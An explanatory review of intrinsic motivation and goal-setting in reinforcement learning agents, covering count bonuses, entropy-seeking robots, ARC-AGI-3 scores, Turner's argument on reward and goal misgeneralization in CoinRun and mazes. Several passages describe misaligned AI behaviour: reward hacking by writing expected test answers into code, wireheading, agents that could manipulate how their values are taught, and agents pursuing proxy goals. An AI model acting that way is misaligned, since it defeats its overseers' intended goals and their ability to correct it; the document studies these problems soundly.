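Take a grid of 100 cells and an agent whose only reward is the count bonus, $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th visit to a cell. If the agent spreads a million steps evenly over the grid, it visits each cell 10,000 times, and the bonus falls to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. After $T$ steps spread evenly over $N$ cells, the bonus is

$$b = \sqrt{N/T}$$

In a grid a hundred times larger, the bonus still falls to 0.01, but only after 100 million steps. Keeping it from ever falling below 0.1 would require adding a new cell at least every 100 steps for as long as the agent ran.

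Designers often rescale rewards during training, which can hide a shrinking reward. Belikov points out that if the scale comes from the latest batch of experience, the reward still ranks episodes even when they have become nearly identical. A researcher who watched only the reward would therefore miss that the agent was encountering less and less that was new.

An agent in a grid of 100 cells can set itself far more than 100 goals by combining simpler ones. There are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to visit ten different cells in a chosen order, more than the agent could work through in the lifetime of any computer. However, once it can walk from any cell to any other, it can achieve all of these goals without learning anything more, so a reward for learning progress would be zero for every one.

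A world's size is a poor measure of how long an agent can keep learning in it. A chessboard has only 64 squares, but people have been learning from chess for centuries. Teodorescu and colleagues want a text-based world to have "depth", meaning that mastering one skill makes more complex skills possible, and to offer many different paths to explore. They also want it to mix easy and unlearnable skills, so that an agent has to find the parts of the world where it can improve.

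Some intrinsic rewards don't fade with familiarity, but they could keep an agent at one activity forever. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, imagine a gambler who wants to follow as many different paths of action as possible and finds a roulette wheel with countless possible bets. The gambler could play forever, because every round adds variety. Belikov similarly expects that an agent rewarded for producing controllable, structured and varied images might cycle through a finite family of them indefinitely.

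### The rule about falling

Moreno-Bote and colleagues illustrate their theory with a simulated four-legged robot known as the Ant, the same robot that learned to walk and jump without a task reward in the work of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues. Its policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\Big[H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) + \alpha H\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

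$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The first term is high when the ant's next action is hard to predict, and the second is high when the result of that action is hard to predict. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. An ant choosing among four equally likely actions gets $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits from the first term. Later bits also count, though for less, as with ordinary rewards, so the ant may do something predictable now if it gains more options afterwards.

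For comparison, a second ant received a reward proportional to its speed towards the right. It settled on running to the right, while the first ant walked, turned, rotated and jumped. Moreno-Bote and colleagues offer this as an illustration of their theory. The first ant's variety is hardly surprising, since its reward measures variety. Its coherent movements are more surprising, since twitching its legs at random would also produce plenty of entropy.

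A rule of the simulation helps to explain this. For both ants, the run ends when the torso touches the ground, and an ant whose run has ended earns no more entropy. Suppose an ant can move in two styles. The careful style gives it four equally likely actions at every step and never makes it fall. The wild style gives it eight, worth 3 bits, but makes it fall on one step in ten. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0$, the values are:

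| Style | If a fall ends the run | If a fall has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ | $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ |
| Wild | $3/(1-0.9 \times 0.9) \approx 15.8$ | $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ |

The objective is the same in both columns, but the better style changes with the rule about falling. In this example, at least, a designer could make the careful style better either by ending the run after a fall or by adding a penalty to the reward function. If the ant carried on after each fall but lost $c$ bits, the wild style would be worth $30 - c$, so any penalty above 10 bits would be enough.

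Moreno-Bote and colleagues deny that the two are equivalent, arguing that an infinite negative reward for falling would produce a rigid policy of staying as far from danger as possible, whereas their ant explores every safe path. This is true of an agent whose only reward is the penalty, but their comparison adds the penalty and removes the reward for entropy at the same time. The penalised ant in the example keeps its reward for entropy and still chooses evenly among four actions.

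They also describe such limits as boundary conditions on behaviour, like dehydration or broken bones in an animal, rather than forces that drive it. This argument works better for animals than for the simulated ant. A broken leg restricts an animal regardless of what anyone decides, but the ant's legs would still work after a fall if the program let the run continue. The program also starts each new run, so the ant never has to learn to get up. Burda and colleagues removed one such influence from their 54 environments by hiding the end of a game from the agent, but they still had to choose what the agent could see and do.

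### Fourteen goals in a kitchen

The ant has no explicit goals. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied agents that do. These agents act in a simulated house called ScienceWorld by reading descriptions and choosing short commands. The researchers kept them in the kitchen and studied a family of goals that lead up to freezing and boiling water. Each goal is a phrase, such as "a substance called water", and the agent succeeds when that exact phrase appears in the description of the room.

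The kitchen is hard to explore. The agent has about 800 valid actions at each step, rising to about 1,500 as it becomes more capable and creates new objects. In 800,000 steps, a random agent came across water 473 times and water in a running sink 68 times, but it never reached any of the hard goals, all of which require getting water first.

After each attempt of up to 30 steps, a program that the researchers call the social peer told the agent which goals it had achieved, out of 14 that they considered relevant. The agent added these to its list and chose later goals from the list. The scores below are averages over ten runs:

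| Agent | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: picks evenly from the goals on its list | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Basic, with a few random steps after each attempt | 80.2 | 59.1 |
| Basic, sometimes going straight on to a second goal | 63.6 | 38.2 |
| Basic, with random steps and second goals | 77.8 | 55.5 |
| The same, preferring goals it achieves about half the time | 87.3 | 76.4 |
| Basic, but practises mostly on memories of common goals | 50.3 | 17.2 |
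| Basic, but the peer names everything it achieves | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gets the 14 goals from the researchers, with no peer | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Gets the 14 goals and 100 impossible ones, with a peer | 67.7 | 42.0 |

Preferring goals of medium difficulty improved results by 9.5 points over the fairest comparison, an agent that had the same exploration methods but picked its goals evenly. The gain on hard goals was larger, but those results varied so much that it could be due to chance.

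Feedback made a much bigger difference. When the peer named everything the agent achieved, the agent collected about 50,000 goals, many of which involved putting containers inside other containers, and scored zero. The researchers conclude that the peer has to give feedback relevant to the goals it "wants to instill in the agent", which is an odd requirement for an agent that is supposed to choose its own. The score measures performance on the researchers' goals, so an agent that had become expert at stacking containers would get the same score as one that had learned nothing. The researchers stopped this version halfway through, at 400,000 steps.

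The result for the agent with 100 impossible goals is the hardest to reconcile with the view that it matters whether goals are self-set. Those goals involved substances with made-up names, and the agent chose none of its 114 goals itself. It still did about as well as the basic agent that chose its own. Pursuing the impossible goals apparently varied its behaviour enough for it to stumble on something useful, which the peer then pointed out. Teodorescu and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents could pick only goals they had already achieved, and that a truly open-ended agent should be able to invent new ones.

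### Finding a hidden goal

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an agent much less information than ScienceWorld, which lists what the agent has achieved. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) says the agent sees coloured grids of 64 by 64 cells, its progress through the levels and the available actions. It must work out for itself what the objects are, what its actions do to them and what completes a level. In one game, it has to discover by trial and error that small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

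The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent gets $(10/100)^2 = 1\%$ for that level. The foundation had ten people try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished.

Discovering the rules can be much harder than using them. In one game from *DiG-bench* (2026), another set of games with hidden rules, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro completed seven of eight levels when given the rules and two when it had to find them. Each result comes from one run, and the run without the rules was shorter, at 1,039 steps against 1,558.

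Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, gives the scores at its release in March, when every model received the same short prompt and no tools. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions.

| Date | Model | Set-up | Score |
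|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | Shared prompt | 0.10% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Shared prompt | 0.20% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Shared prompt | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Shared prompt | 0.50% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, compared with 35.2% with the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's harness, that model solved all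 six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had completed more than the first level.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a higher score, 100% for a system called Tycho, but Tycho's creators reported that score themselves, and it covers only the easier public games.

These models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar world, at least in small puzzles without randomness. In March, a sceptic could have argued that they couldn't, and so would never form goals from those rules. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the mechanics of each game in a compact notation of its own, much as the agent with the coloured keys learned a general rule about keys and doors.

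But the designers of these games choose the winning condition in advance and hide it from the agent, and the prompt in the March tests included the sentence "Your goal is to win." Discovering the condition takes skill, but the agent doesn't choose it. Suppose an agent worked out the colour-matching rule, lost interest, and spent the rest of the game making symmetrical patterns. This would be a much better example of a self-set goal, but the agent would score nothing, just like one that never understood the game.

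ARC Prize's description of goal-setting has moved closer to what its games measure. The paper defines "goal-setting" as finding interesting or desirable future states and mentions the agent's "own intrinsic drive". In September, the foundation described it as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards" and acknowledged that the games have closed-ended mechanics and goals. Even the human testers had an outside reason to win, because they received $5 for each game they completed.

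### Stakes that somebody programmed

A simulated agent doesn't need food, get hurt or wear out unless somebody programs it to. Adding such limits can produce goals that are not in the reward. Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, gave agents an energy level and the same kind of path-entropy objective as the ant, in a world they could only partly observe. The agents switched between heading for food and exploring between food sources, depending on their energy and on what they believed about the world. The objective contains no preference for food, but eating is worthwhile because it lets the agent keep moving.

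Belikov proposes a similar arrangement to stop agents from playing with one toy forever. After each action $a_t$, the energy level $e$ changes by

$$e_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(e_t - c(a_t) + \text{food}_t,\; 0,\; e_{\max}\big)$$

where $c(a_t)$ is the cost of the action, and "clip" keeps the result between zero and the maximum. Food earns no reward. Instead, low energy makes the agent's movements weaker and more random, which reduces its empowerment, the amount of control its actions give it.

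Suppose the toy is a switch with eight settings. A fully charged agent can choose any of them, so its empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If low energy makes the switch land on a random setting half the time, the agent gets the setting it chose with probability $0.5 + 0.5/8 \approx 0.56$, and its empowerment drops to about 0.8 bits. It then has a reason to leave the switch, find food and come back. Belikov wants to test this by comparing such an agent with one whose energy level has no effect on its movements. If the second agent stays at the switch, the first left because of its need for food, which is built in with a few lines of code.

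A programmed need can affect behaviour just as a real one does, so experiments like these can show how goals develop out of needs, but not how needs develop without a designer. A simulated agent can also learn from dying, which an animal can't. An ant that falls in its five-hundredth run begins the next one with everything it has learned, so each fall improves the policy.

### Worlds that grow

An obvious way to address the problem of exhaustion is to keep expanding the environment. Belikov argues that open-endedness needs a continually expanding range of challenges, and suggests that competing agents could supply them by disrupting each other's routines. He also notes that this could fail if two agents divided up the territory so that each kept a toy to itself.

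In 2019, Wang, Lehman and colleagues built POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), a well-known growing world. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses and creates new courses by altering old ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it favours courses unlike the earlier ones. It also tries walkers from one course on another. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers trained on them from scratch, but POET solved them with walkers that had first trained on other courses.

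POET therefore takes longer to run out of new problems, and it shows that agents can learn skills in a changing world that they can't learn in a fixed one. But every walker is rewarded for moving forward and penalised for falling, so the final goal stays the same on each new course. The variety of courses also depends on the kinds of obstacle the designers included.

OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) relaxes both restrictions. A language model proposes the next task and writes the code for it, including the simulated world, the reward and a test for success. A language model also judges whether the task is interestingly different from similar ones in an archive. Nobody lists the tasks in advance, so the system as a whole escapes in the second sense. But the agent that learns a task doesn't choose it, unless we count the language model as part of the agent, as Colas and colleagues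 did with the mechanism that picks Agent57's settings. The model that judges what is interesting was trained on human writing, and the agent's experience doesn't retrain it.

Other systems generate the world as the agent moves through it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can explore in real time, and the scene stays consistent for a few minutes. An agent could in principle request the world it wanted next, a choice the designer would normally make. But a few minutes is too short for most goals that build on earlier ones, and a generated world has no built-in rule for what counts as success.

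What we mean by growth also matters. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict its products. The products must be novel, meaning that an observer who stopped learning would find later ones increasingly hard to predict, and learnable, meaning that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts them better.

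The coin-flip screen fails this test because later flips are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A grid that adds a blank cell every 100 steps fails too. It would keep the count bonus at 0.1 or above forever, but an observer who had seen a few blank cells could predict the rest. POET's courses pass until an observer has learned how its limited set of obstacles can vary.

The definition depends on the observer, so a system could be open-ended for a person but have nothing new left for a faster learner. It also applies to what a system produces, not how it chooses. A generator that always ranked tasks by the same formula could meet the definition indefinitely if its world were rich enough. Growth can address the first limit of simulations, but it doesn't show that an agent's own learning has changed how it selects goals.

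### Robots with bodies

Physical robots avoid some of these problems, since nobody has to program friction or decide which objects a room can contain. Kaplan and Oudeyer's robot on the play mat was encouraging because its pursuits kept changing without a task. *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) describes a later, less encouraging experiment. Merrick built a crab-like Lego robot with one motor for the legs on each side, and rewarded it for novelty, for interest (meaning moderate novelty) or for competence. Each version ran five times for about half an hour.

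All three versions repeated patterns of movement more consistently than a robot with random rewards did, but the patterns were mostly very simple, such as raising and lowering the legs. Some versions found cycles of up to 106 postures, which they repeated two or three times for no obvious purpose. None of them learned to walk. An earlier, simpler robot with one motor for all its legs did learn to walk, but its reward specifically favoured repeating cycles and penalised standing still.

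Much could still depend on the designer's choices. The formula for interest normally gave a negative reward for very familiar postures. When Merrick left out this penalty, the starting posture kept a tiny positive value while every untried posture began at zero. The robot always chose the action with the highest value, so it stayed in its starting posture for the whole run.

The novelty-seeking version of Merrick's robot did about as well as the one that sought interest, although researchers in the field commonly believed that random sensor readings would distract a robot that sought novelty. She suggests that random readings don't recur consistently enough for the robot to learn to seek them out. This would fit the simulated results, since an agent can always go back to a television but not to a stray sensor reading.

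These experiments are old, and the robots learned with very small networks, so their failure to walk is weak evidence of what a current system could do. Having a body also didn't give the crab anything to lose, because it could sense its motors, tilt and acceleration but not its battery, and so could not learn to avoid running flat. A much better test would be a robot that could sense its charge and had to find its own power in an ordinary building for several months. Somebody would still have chosen its sensors, motors and reward, but the building would keep changing, and an empty battery would stop the robot without any rule to end the run.

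## Is there always a fixed rule above the goals an agent sets?

In nearly all the systems described so far, a designer wrote the measure the agent used to pick its goals. This could just be how engineers happen to work, but several researchers argue that it is unavoidable because something has to pick the goals.

Daniel Dewey made an early version of this argument in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He held that a reinforcement learner has the same goal in every environment, which is to maximise expected reward. Its goal can seem to change with the environment, because it learns to open red doors in a building where red doors earn a reward and blue doors where blue ones do. But the doors are only a means, and the agent would ignore them if it found an easier way to get the reward.

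Dewey proposed a different kind of agent, the value learner, which starts out unsure what it should value. It holds a probability for each candidate utility function $U$ and, leaving aside chance in the environment, scores a plan by

$$\sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where $h$ is everything the agent will have done and observed if it follows the plan. *Value learners and wireheading* discusses the case of a drone delivering a sandwich. Suppose the drone thinks it equally likely that the customer is at the office or in the park, and it scores 1 for the right address and 0 for the wrong one. Flying straight to the office has an expected score of 0.5. If stopping to ask costs 0.1, asking first scores 0.9, so the drone asks.

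The customer tells the drone where to go, but a designer wrote the rule that makes the drone act on the customer's answer. That rule, $P(U \mid h)$, determines which observations can change the drone's values. With a different rule, the same drone might take orders from a passer-by.

Some agents that learn their values also have a reason to interfere with what they are taught. A badly designed delivery drone, for example, might ask for its destination from whichever person was likely to name the nearest address. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when agents have this motive and describes an "indifferent" agent that lacks it.

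### Does the regress have to end in an objective?

Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue for a fixed objective without relying on any particular design. An animal walks to a well because it is thirsty, but something must explain why thirst, rather than hunger or curiosity, governs its behaviour at that moment. If a higher goal explains it, the same question applies to that goal, and so on forever. They call this regress the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, the little man in the head who would need another little man in his own head.

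One way to stop the regress, in which each goal needs something above it to switch it on, is to put a single objective at the top, such as exploring or surviving. If the objective is survival, thirst is a temporary drive that serves it, and reaching one of two nearby wells is a temporary goal that serves the thirst. The goal ends when the animal reaches the well, and the drive ends when it has drunk. The objective never ends, so nothing further is needed to switch it on.

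This explains how one permanent objective could stop the regress, but not why only a permanent objective could. Their review also describes drive theory, in which several drives compete at the top. The competition doesn't need a higher goal to settle it, because one drive, such as thirst, could win by being stronger. Moreno-Bote and colleagues object that several competing reward functions would leave more unknown functions to discover. That is a fair complaint about a theory, but it doesn't show that animals have only one reward function. The review's glossary also defines the objective as "unique and immutable," so those two properties are assumptions rather than results.

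The regress of rules for choosing goals may end in a procedure that does not rank goals. An agent that chooses its goals by rolling a die, for example, follows a fixed procedure that favours no goal over another. Or suppose an agent has one rule for ranking goals and another for revising rankings, and each can rewrite the other. After enough rewriting, neither rule might resemble what the designer wrote. The code that carries out the rewriting would stay the same, but it would not be an objective.

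### Turning two goals into one reward

Gershman's observation that two levels of choice can be rewritten as one looks like a more rigorous argument for a fixed rule, because it applies to any agent that fits his framework. Take a robot that can be in a kitchen, a hall or a garden, with the hall in the middle. It has two possible goals, being in the kitchen and being in the garden. The rewriting goes like this:

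1. Write down a reward function for each goal. $R_K$ is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and $R_G$ is 1 in the garden and 0 elsewhere. When the robot changes its goal, its reward function changes.
2. Add the current goal $g$ to the state. The robot is no longer just "in the hall" but "in the hall, aiming for the garden".
3. Define one reward over the larger state: $\bar R(s,g) = R_g(s)$. It is 1 whenever the robot is where its current goal requires, and this function never changes.
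4. Count choosing a goal as an action, which changes $g$.

These steps aren't quite enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that maximised $\bar R$ could stand in the kitchen with "kitchen" as its goal and get a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Walking back and forth, which earns a reward every second step, returns only $0.9/(1-0.81) \approx 4.7$. So the rewritten version also needs whatever made the original robot move on. Suppose the robot valued only goals that differed from the last one it had reached.

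5. Add the last goal reached, $\ell$, to the state, and let

$$\bar R(s,g,\ell) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = g \text{ and } g \neq \ell \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The larger state has $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations, and two of them earn a reward. If the robot starts in the kitchen, having just reached it, a run looks like this, with $\ell$ updated after each reward:

| Step | Place | Current goal | Last goal reached | Reward |
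|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | Garden | Kitchen | 0 |
| 2 | Garden | Garden | Kitchen | 1 |
| 3 | Hall | Kitchen | Garden | 0 |
| 4 | Kitchen | Kitchen | Garden | 1 |

Staying in the kitchen now earns nothing. The robot's goal changes but the reward function stays the same, so a critic can claim that the robot only ever had one goal, to alternate. The same method works for an agent that chooses goals by expected prediction error, although its larger state would have to include all its value estimates.

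The rewriting moves the line between the agent and its environment, though, without changing the robot. Gershman makes this point about hunger, which a modeller can treat either as part of the animal or as part of the situation the animal responds to. In the same way, the rewriting treats the robot's own goal as part of its situation.

Gershman keeps the two levels partly because they make planning easier. Once the robot has chosen the garden, it needs to plan over only three places instead of 12 combinations. But the robot may then persist with a goal that is no longer worthwhile, as people often do. If someone locked the garden door, a robot that recalculated the single reward at every step would look for something else to do, while a robot with two levels might keep pushing at the door. So two designs that are equivalent in theory can behave differently when planning is imperfect.

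### A description is not a mechanism

It is easy to find a reward that an agent maximises. If $\pi(s)$ is the action that an agent takes in state $s$, let

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent maximises this reward, and so does a stone, whose only action is to lie still. Dewey noted that any agent can be written as a maximiser. This doesn't contradict the five axioms that Bowling and colleagues identified, which concern an agent's preferences between all possible options, not just the choices it makes.

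People do something similar less formally when behaviour surprises them. Gershman describes an experiment in which Chu and Schulz fixed pencils to a wall, some within a child's easy reach and some that required a jump. Most children who were told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to play a game to get one tended to jump. An observer could say that both groups maximised one reward, pencils plus fun, but the observer would have added the fun after seeing the children jump.

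A well-known thought experiment about a "blue-minimizing robot" shows what such descriptions leave out. The robot moves forward, scans with its camera, and fires a laser at any part of the image where the blue value passes a threshold. It appears to have the goal of ridding the world of blue. When it is put in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, it fires at the hologram repeatedly and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it fires at yellow things and doesn't resist the lens. Adding a module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms perfectly makes no difference if the firing doesn't depend on what the module knows.

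A second robot might plan its actions. It predicts that shooting any blue patch will change the patch's colour, gives a low score to futures with blue in them, and chooses the action with the best score. It would also fire at the hologram forever, because its prediction about holograms is wrong, so an observer could not tell the two robots apart. But if an engineer corrected that prediction, the second robot would stop firing at the hologram and might go for the projector, because it uses its predictions to pursue an objective. The same correction would have no effect on the first robot, which has only a habit that usually produces the same result.

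There is a way to make the outside view less arbitrary. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of a record of behaviour $\tau$. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some unknown reward $R$, and the other treats it as a "device" that follows some unknown table of moves $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

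Here $\eta$ is the prior plausibility of each reward or table. The system counts as goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable under the agent explanation.

Suppose a system passes through ten places, has four possible moves in each, and always goes right. Suppose also that there are 100 equally plausible rewards, one of which is for going right, and that an agent with that reward goes right 90% of the time. Under the agent explanation, the probability of the record is at least $0.01 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.0035$. If all tables of moves are equally plausible, its probability under the device explanation is $1/4^{10}$, or about one in a million, so the record strongly favors the agent explanation.

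A reward tailored to one record of behaviour gets no such advantage. Covering every possible record would take about a million such rewards, each with a plausibility of one in a million, so the agent explanation would do no better than the table. Describing an agent as maximising a reward is informative only when the reward is simpler than the behaviour. The comparison still can't distinguish the two robots in the room with the hologram, because they behave identically there.

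By this standard, some of the agents in earlier sections do contain a fixed rule. The agent with the coloured keys uses a formula to score each goal before it chooses one, so changing the formula would immediately change its choices. The curious agents of Burda and colleagues are a less clear case. The training program calculates their curiosity reward, but the policy only receives images and produces actions. If an engineer deleted the formula after training, the policy would play exactly as before.

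### Discovering the learning rule

Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, went further than learning a policy and had a system learn the rule by which policies improve. In outline, it works like this:

1. Many agents learn at the same time in many different environments.
2. A separate network, the meta-network, reads each agent's recent experience and produces targets. The agent adjusts its policy and its predictions towards them.
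3. An outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that the agents it trains collect more reward.

In temporal difference learning, a researcher decides that the agent should predict its future reward. Here the researchers left the meaning of some predictions open, and the system learned what was useful to predict. The rule it discovered outperformed hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games.

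In this system, the agent's learning rule changes while the discovery is under way. But as in the meta-learning systems described earlier, the outer loop has a fixed measure, which is the total reward the agents collect. The environments' designers decided what earns that reward. If a candidate rule made agents curious at the expense of their scores, the outer loop would weaken that tendency.

| What changes | What decides the direction of change |
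|---|---|
| An agent's policy | The meta-network's targets |
| The meta-network | The agents' total reward |
| How the environments give reward | Nothing inside the system |

According to Gershman, such methods are useful because they give a system another place to store knowledge. For instance, a learned reward function can record what a set of tasks has in common, so that each new agent doesn't have to rediscover it.

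Researchers could make the outer measure learnable too, but then they would need a way to tell better measures from worse ones. Alternatively, they could let measures multiply or die out depending on what happened to the agents that used them, roughly as natural selection did with animal drives. That process would have no objective in the sense Moreno-Bote and colleagues need, because nothing in it represents or ranks outcomes.

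The outer loop also stops eventually. If a researcher trains a new agent with the finished rule, the agent has a fixed learning rule that no person wrote, and the measure that selected the rule is no longer applied. The researcher has to test whether the rule still does well on that measure in an unfamiliar environment.

### What reward does to a policy

The critic also assumes that an agent trained on a reward pursues that reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that such an agent need not pursue it. His argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions.

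Suppose a robot's policy stores a number $x$, and when the robot sees a crisp packet, its chance of picking it up is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. At first $x$ is 0, so the chance is 50%. The robot picks up the packet and earns a reward of 1. In the simplest version of the method, with a step size of 1, $x$ rises by the reward times one minus the probability of the action taken, which is $1 \times (1-0.5) = 0.5$. Next time, the chance is about 62%. The reward determined how much $x$ rose and was then discarded. The policy still maps an image of a crisp packet to an action, and nothing in it has to refer to reward.

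Turner says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent by strengthening whatever the agent was computing when it acted. A robot rewarded for putting away litter was presumably computing something about litter. If it later learned that a button delivers reward, it would not automatically have a motive to press it. In Turner's view, a real reward optimiser would reliably choose the reward if it could either get the reward or finish the task, but not both.

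Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without making it what people want. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same comparison and cites the invention of birth control.

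Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner notes that these theorems typically require the agent to explore everything. An agent that met their conditions would travel across the world for a drug if the drug were rewarding enough. Real agents never explore that widely, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

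*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's conclusion does seem much weaker for an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the best, because such an agent uses its estimate of the reward every time it acts. This is close to the agent Dewey had in mind. So Dewey may be right about an agent built to maximise expected reward, but Turner is right that training on reward need not produce one.

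Language models are a harder case because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay left this case open, and he has since said that this exposure makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought. He still distinguishes reward-seeking from the common practice of passing a programming test by writing the expected answers into the code, which may show only that training rewarded such shortcuts.

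*Two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent steers towards from the measure of success it learns from. Once training ends, the agent still steers towards those states but no longer learns from the measure. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, does both at once, and the measure can still correct its steering.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues showed that a trained agent can pursue something other than its reward. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

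They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new setting but appeared to use them for a different goal. The designer of the cleaning robot described earlier chose a reward that measured the wrong thing. The reward in CoinRun was correct because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent got it if and only if it collected the coin.

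Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

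In the second game, the training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape, so the agent's preference for colour must have come from the network or the training method. In the third, keys had been scarce and useful during training. After training, collecting spare keys only delayed the reward, so the agent was pursuing what had once been a means to reward, even though this lowered its return.

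The researchers trained together the CoinRun agent's two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and found that they had learned different substitutes for the coin. Further tests suggested that the actor had learned to move right, not to look for a wall. The critic had learned to value a location. If two parts of one agent can learn different goals, there may be no single rule above them. "Move right" may also be more like the first blue-shooting robot's habit than a plan. The agent still responded to coins a little, since it missed them somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see them would have.

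The departure was also easy to prevent. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. The problem was harder to prevent in the maze, where the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region around the corner.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 1 in the other 99% and, at worst, 0 in these, for an average of 0.99. If training can stop once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can stop with this mouse. In new mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the mouse would score 0. Their theorem shows that such a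 policy can meet the stopping condition, not that training will find it, so it is compatible with 2% having been enough in CoinRun.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training an agent to minimize regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's score. An adversary picks the mazes where regret is highest. For the corner-seeking mouse, it would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret in those mazes is 1, so its policy could no longer pass training. The researchers prove that if a policy's highest regret is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable, its score stays within 0.02 of the best possible under any new mixture of the same mazes. In their experiments, current approximations to this method resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training did, but not always. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual mazes.

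Making an agent more capable doesn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased estimate of reward. A better model of the world would make its plans for the wrong goal more effective. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. The paper relays a conjecture that it did so because it had learned to be helpful in general.

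Researchers usually have to infer a learned goal from behaviour, but they can inspect a readable policy directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a policy as a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. Its agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. The agent solved the task, but it had not learned to look for the goal. After training with the goal and the lava in varying places, it solved the randomised task too, and its tree was still readable.

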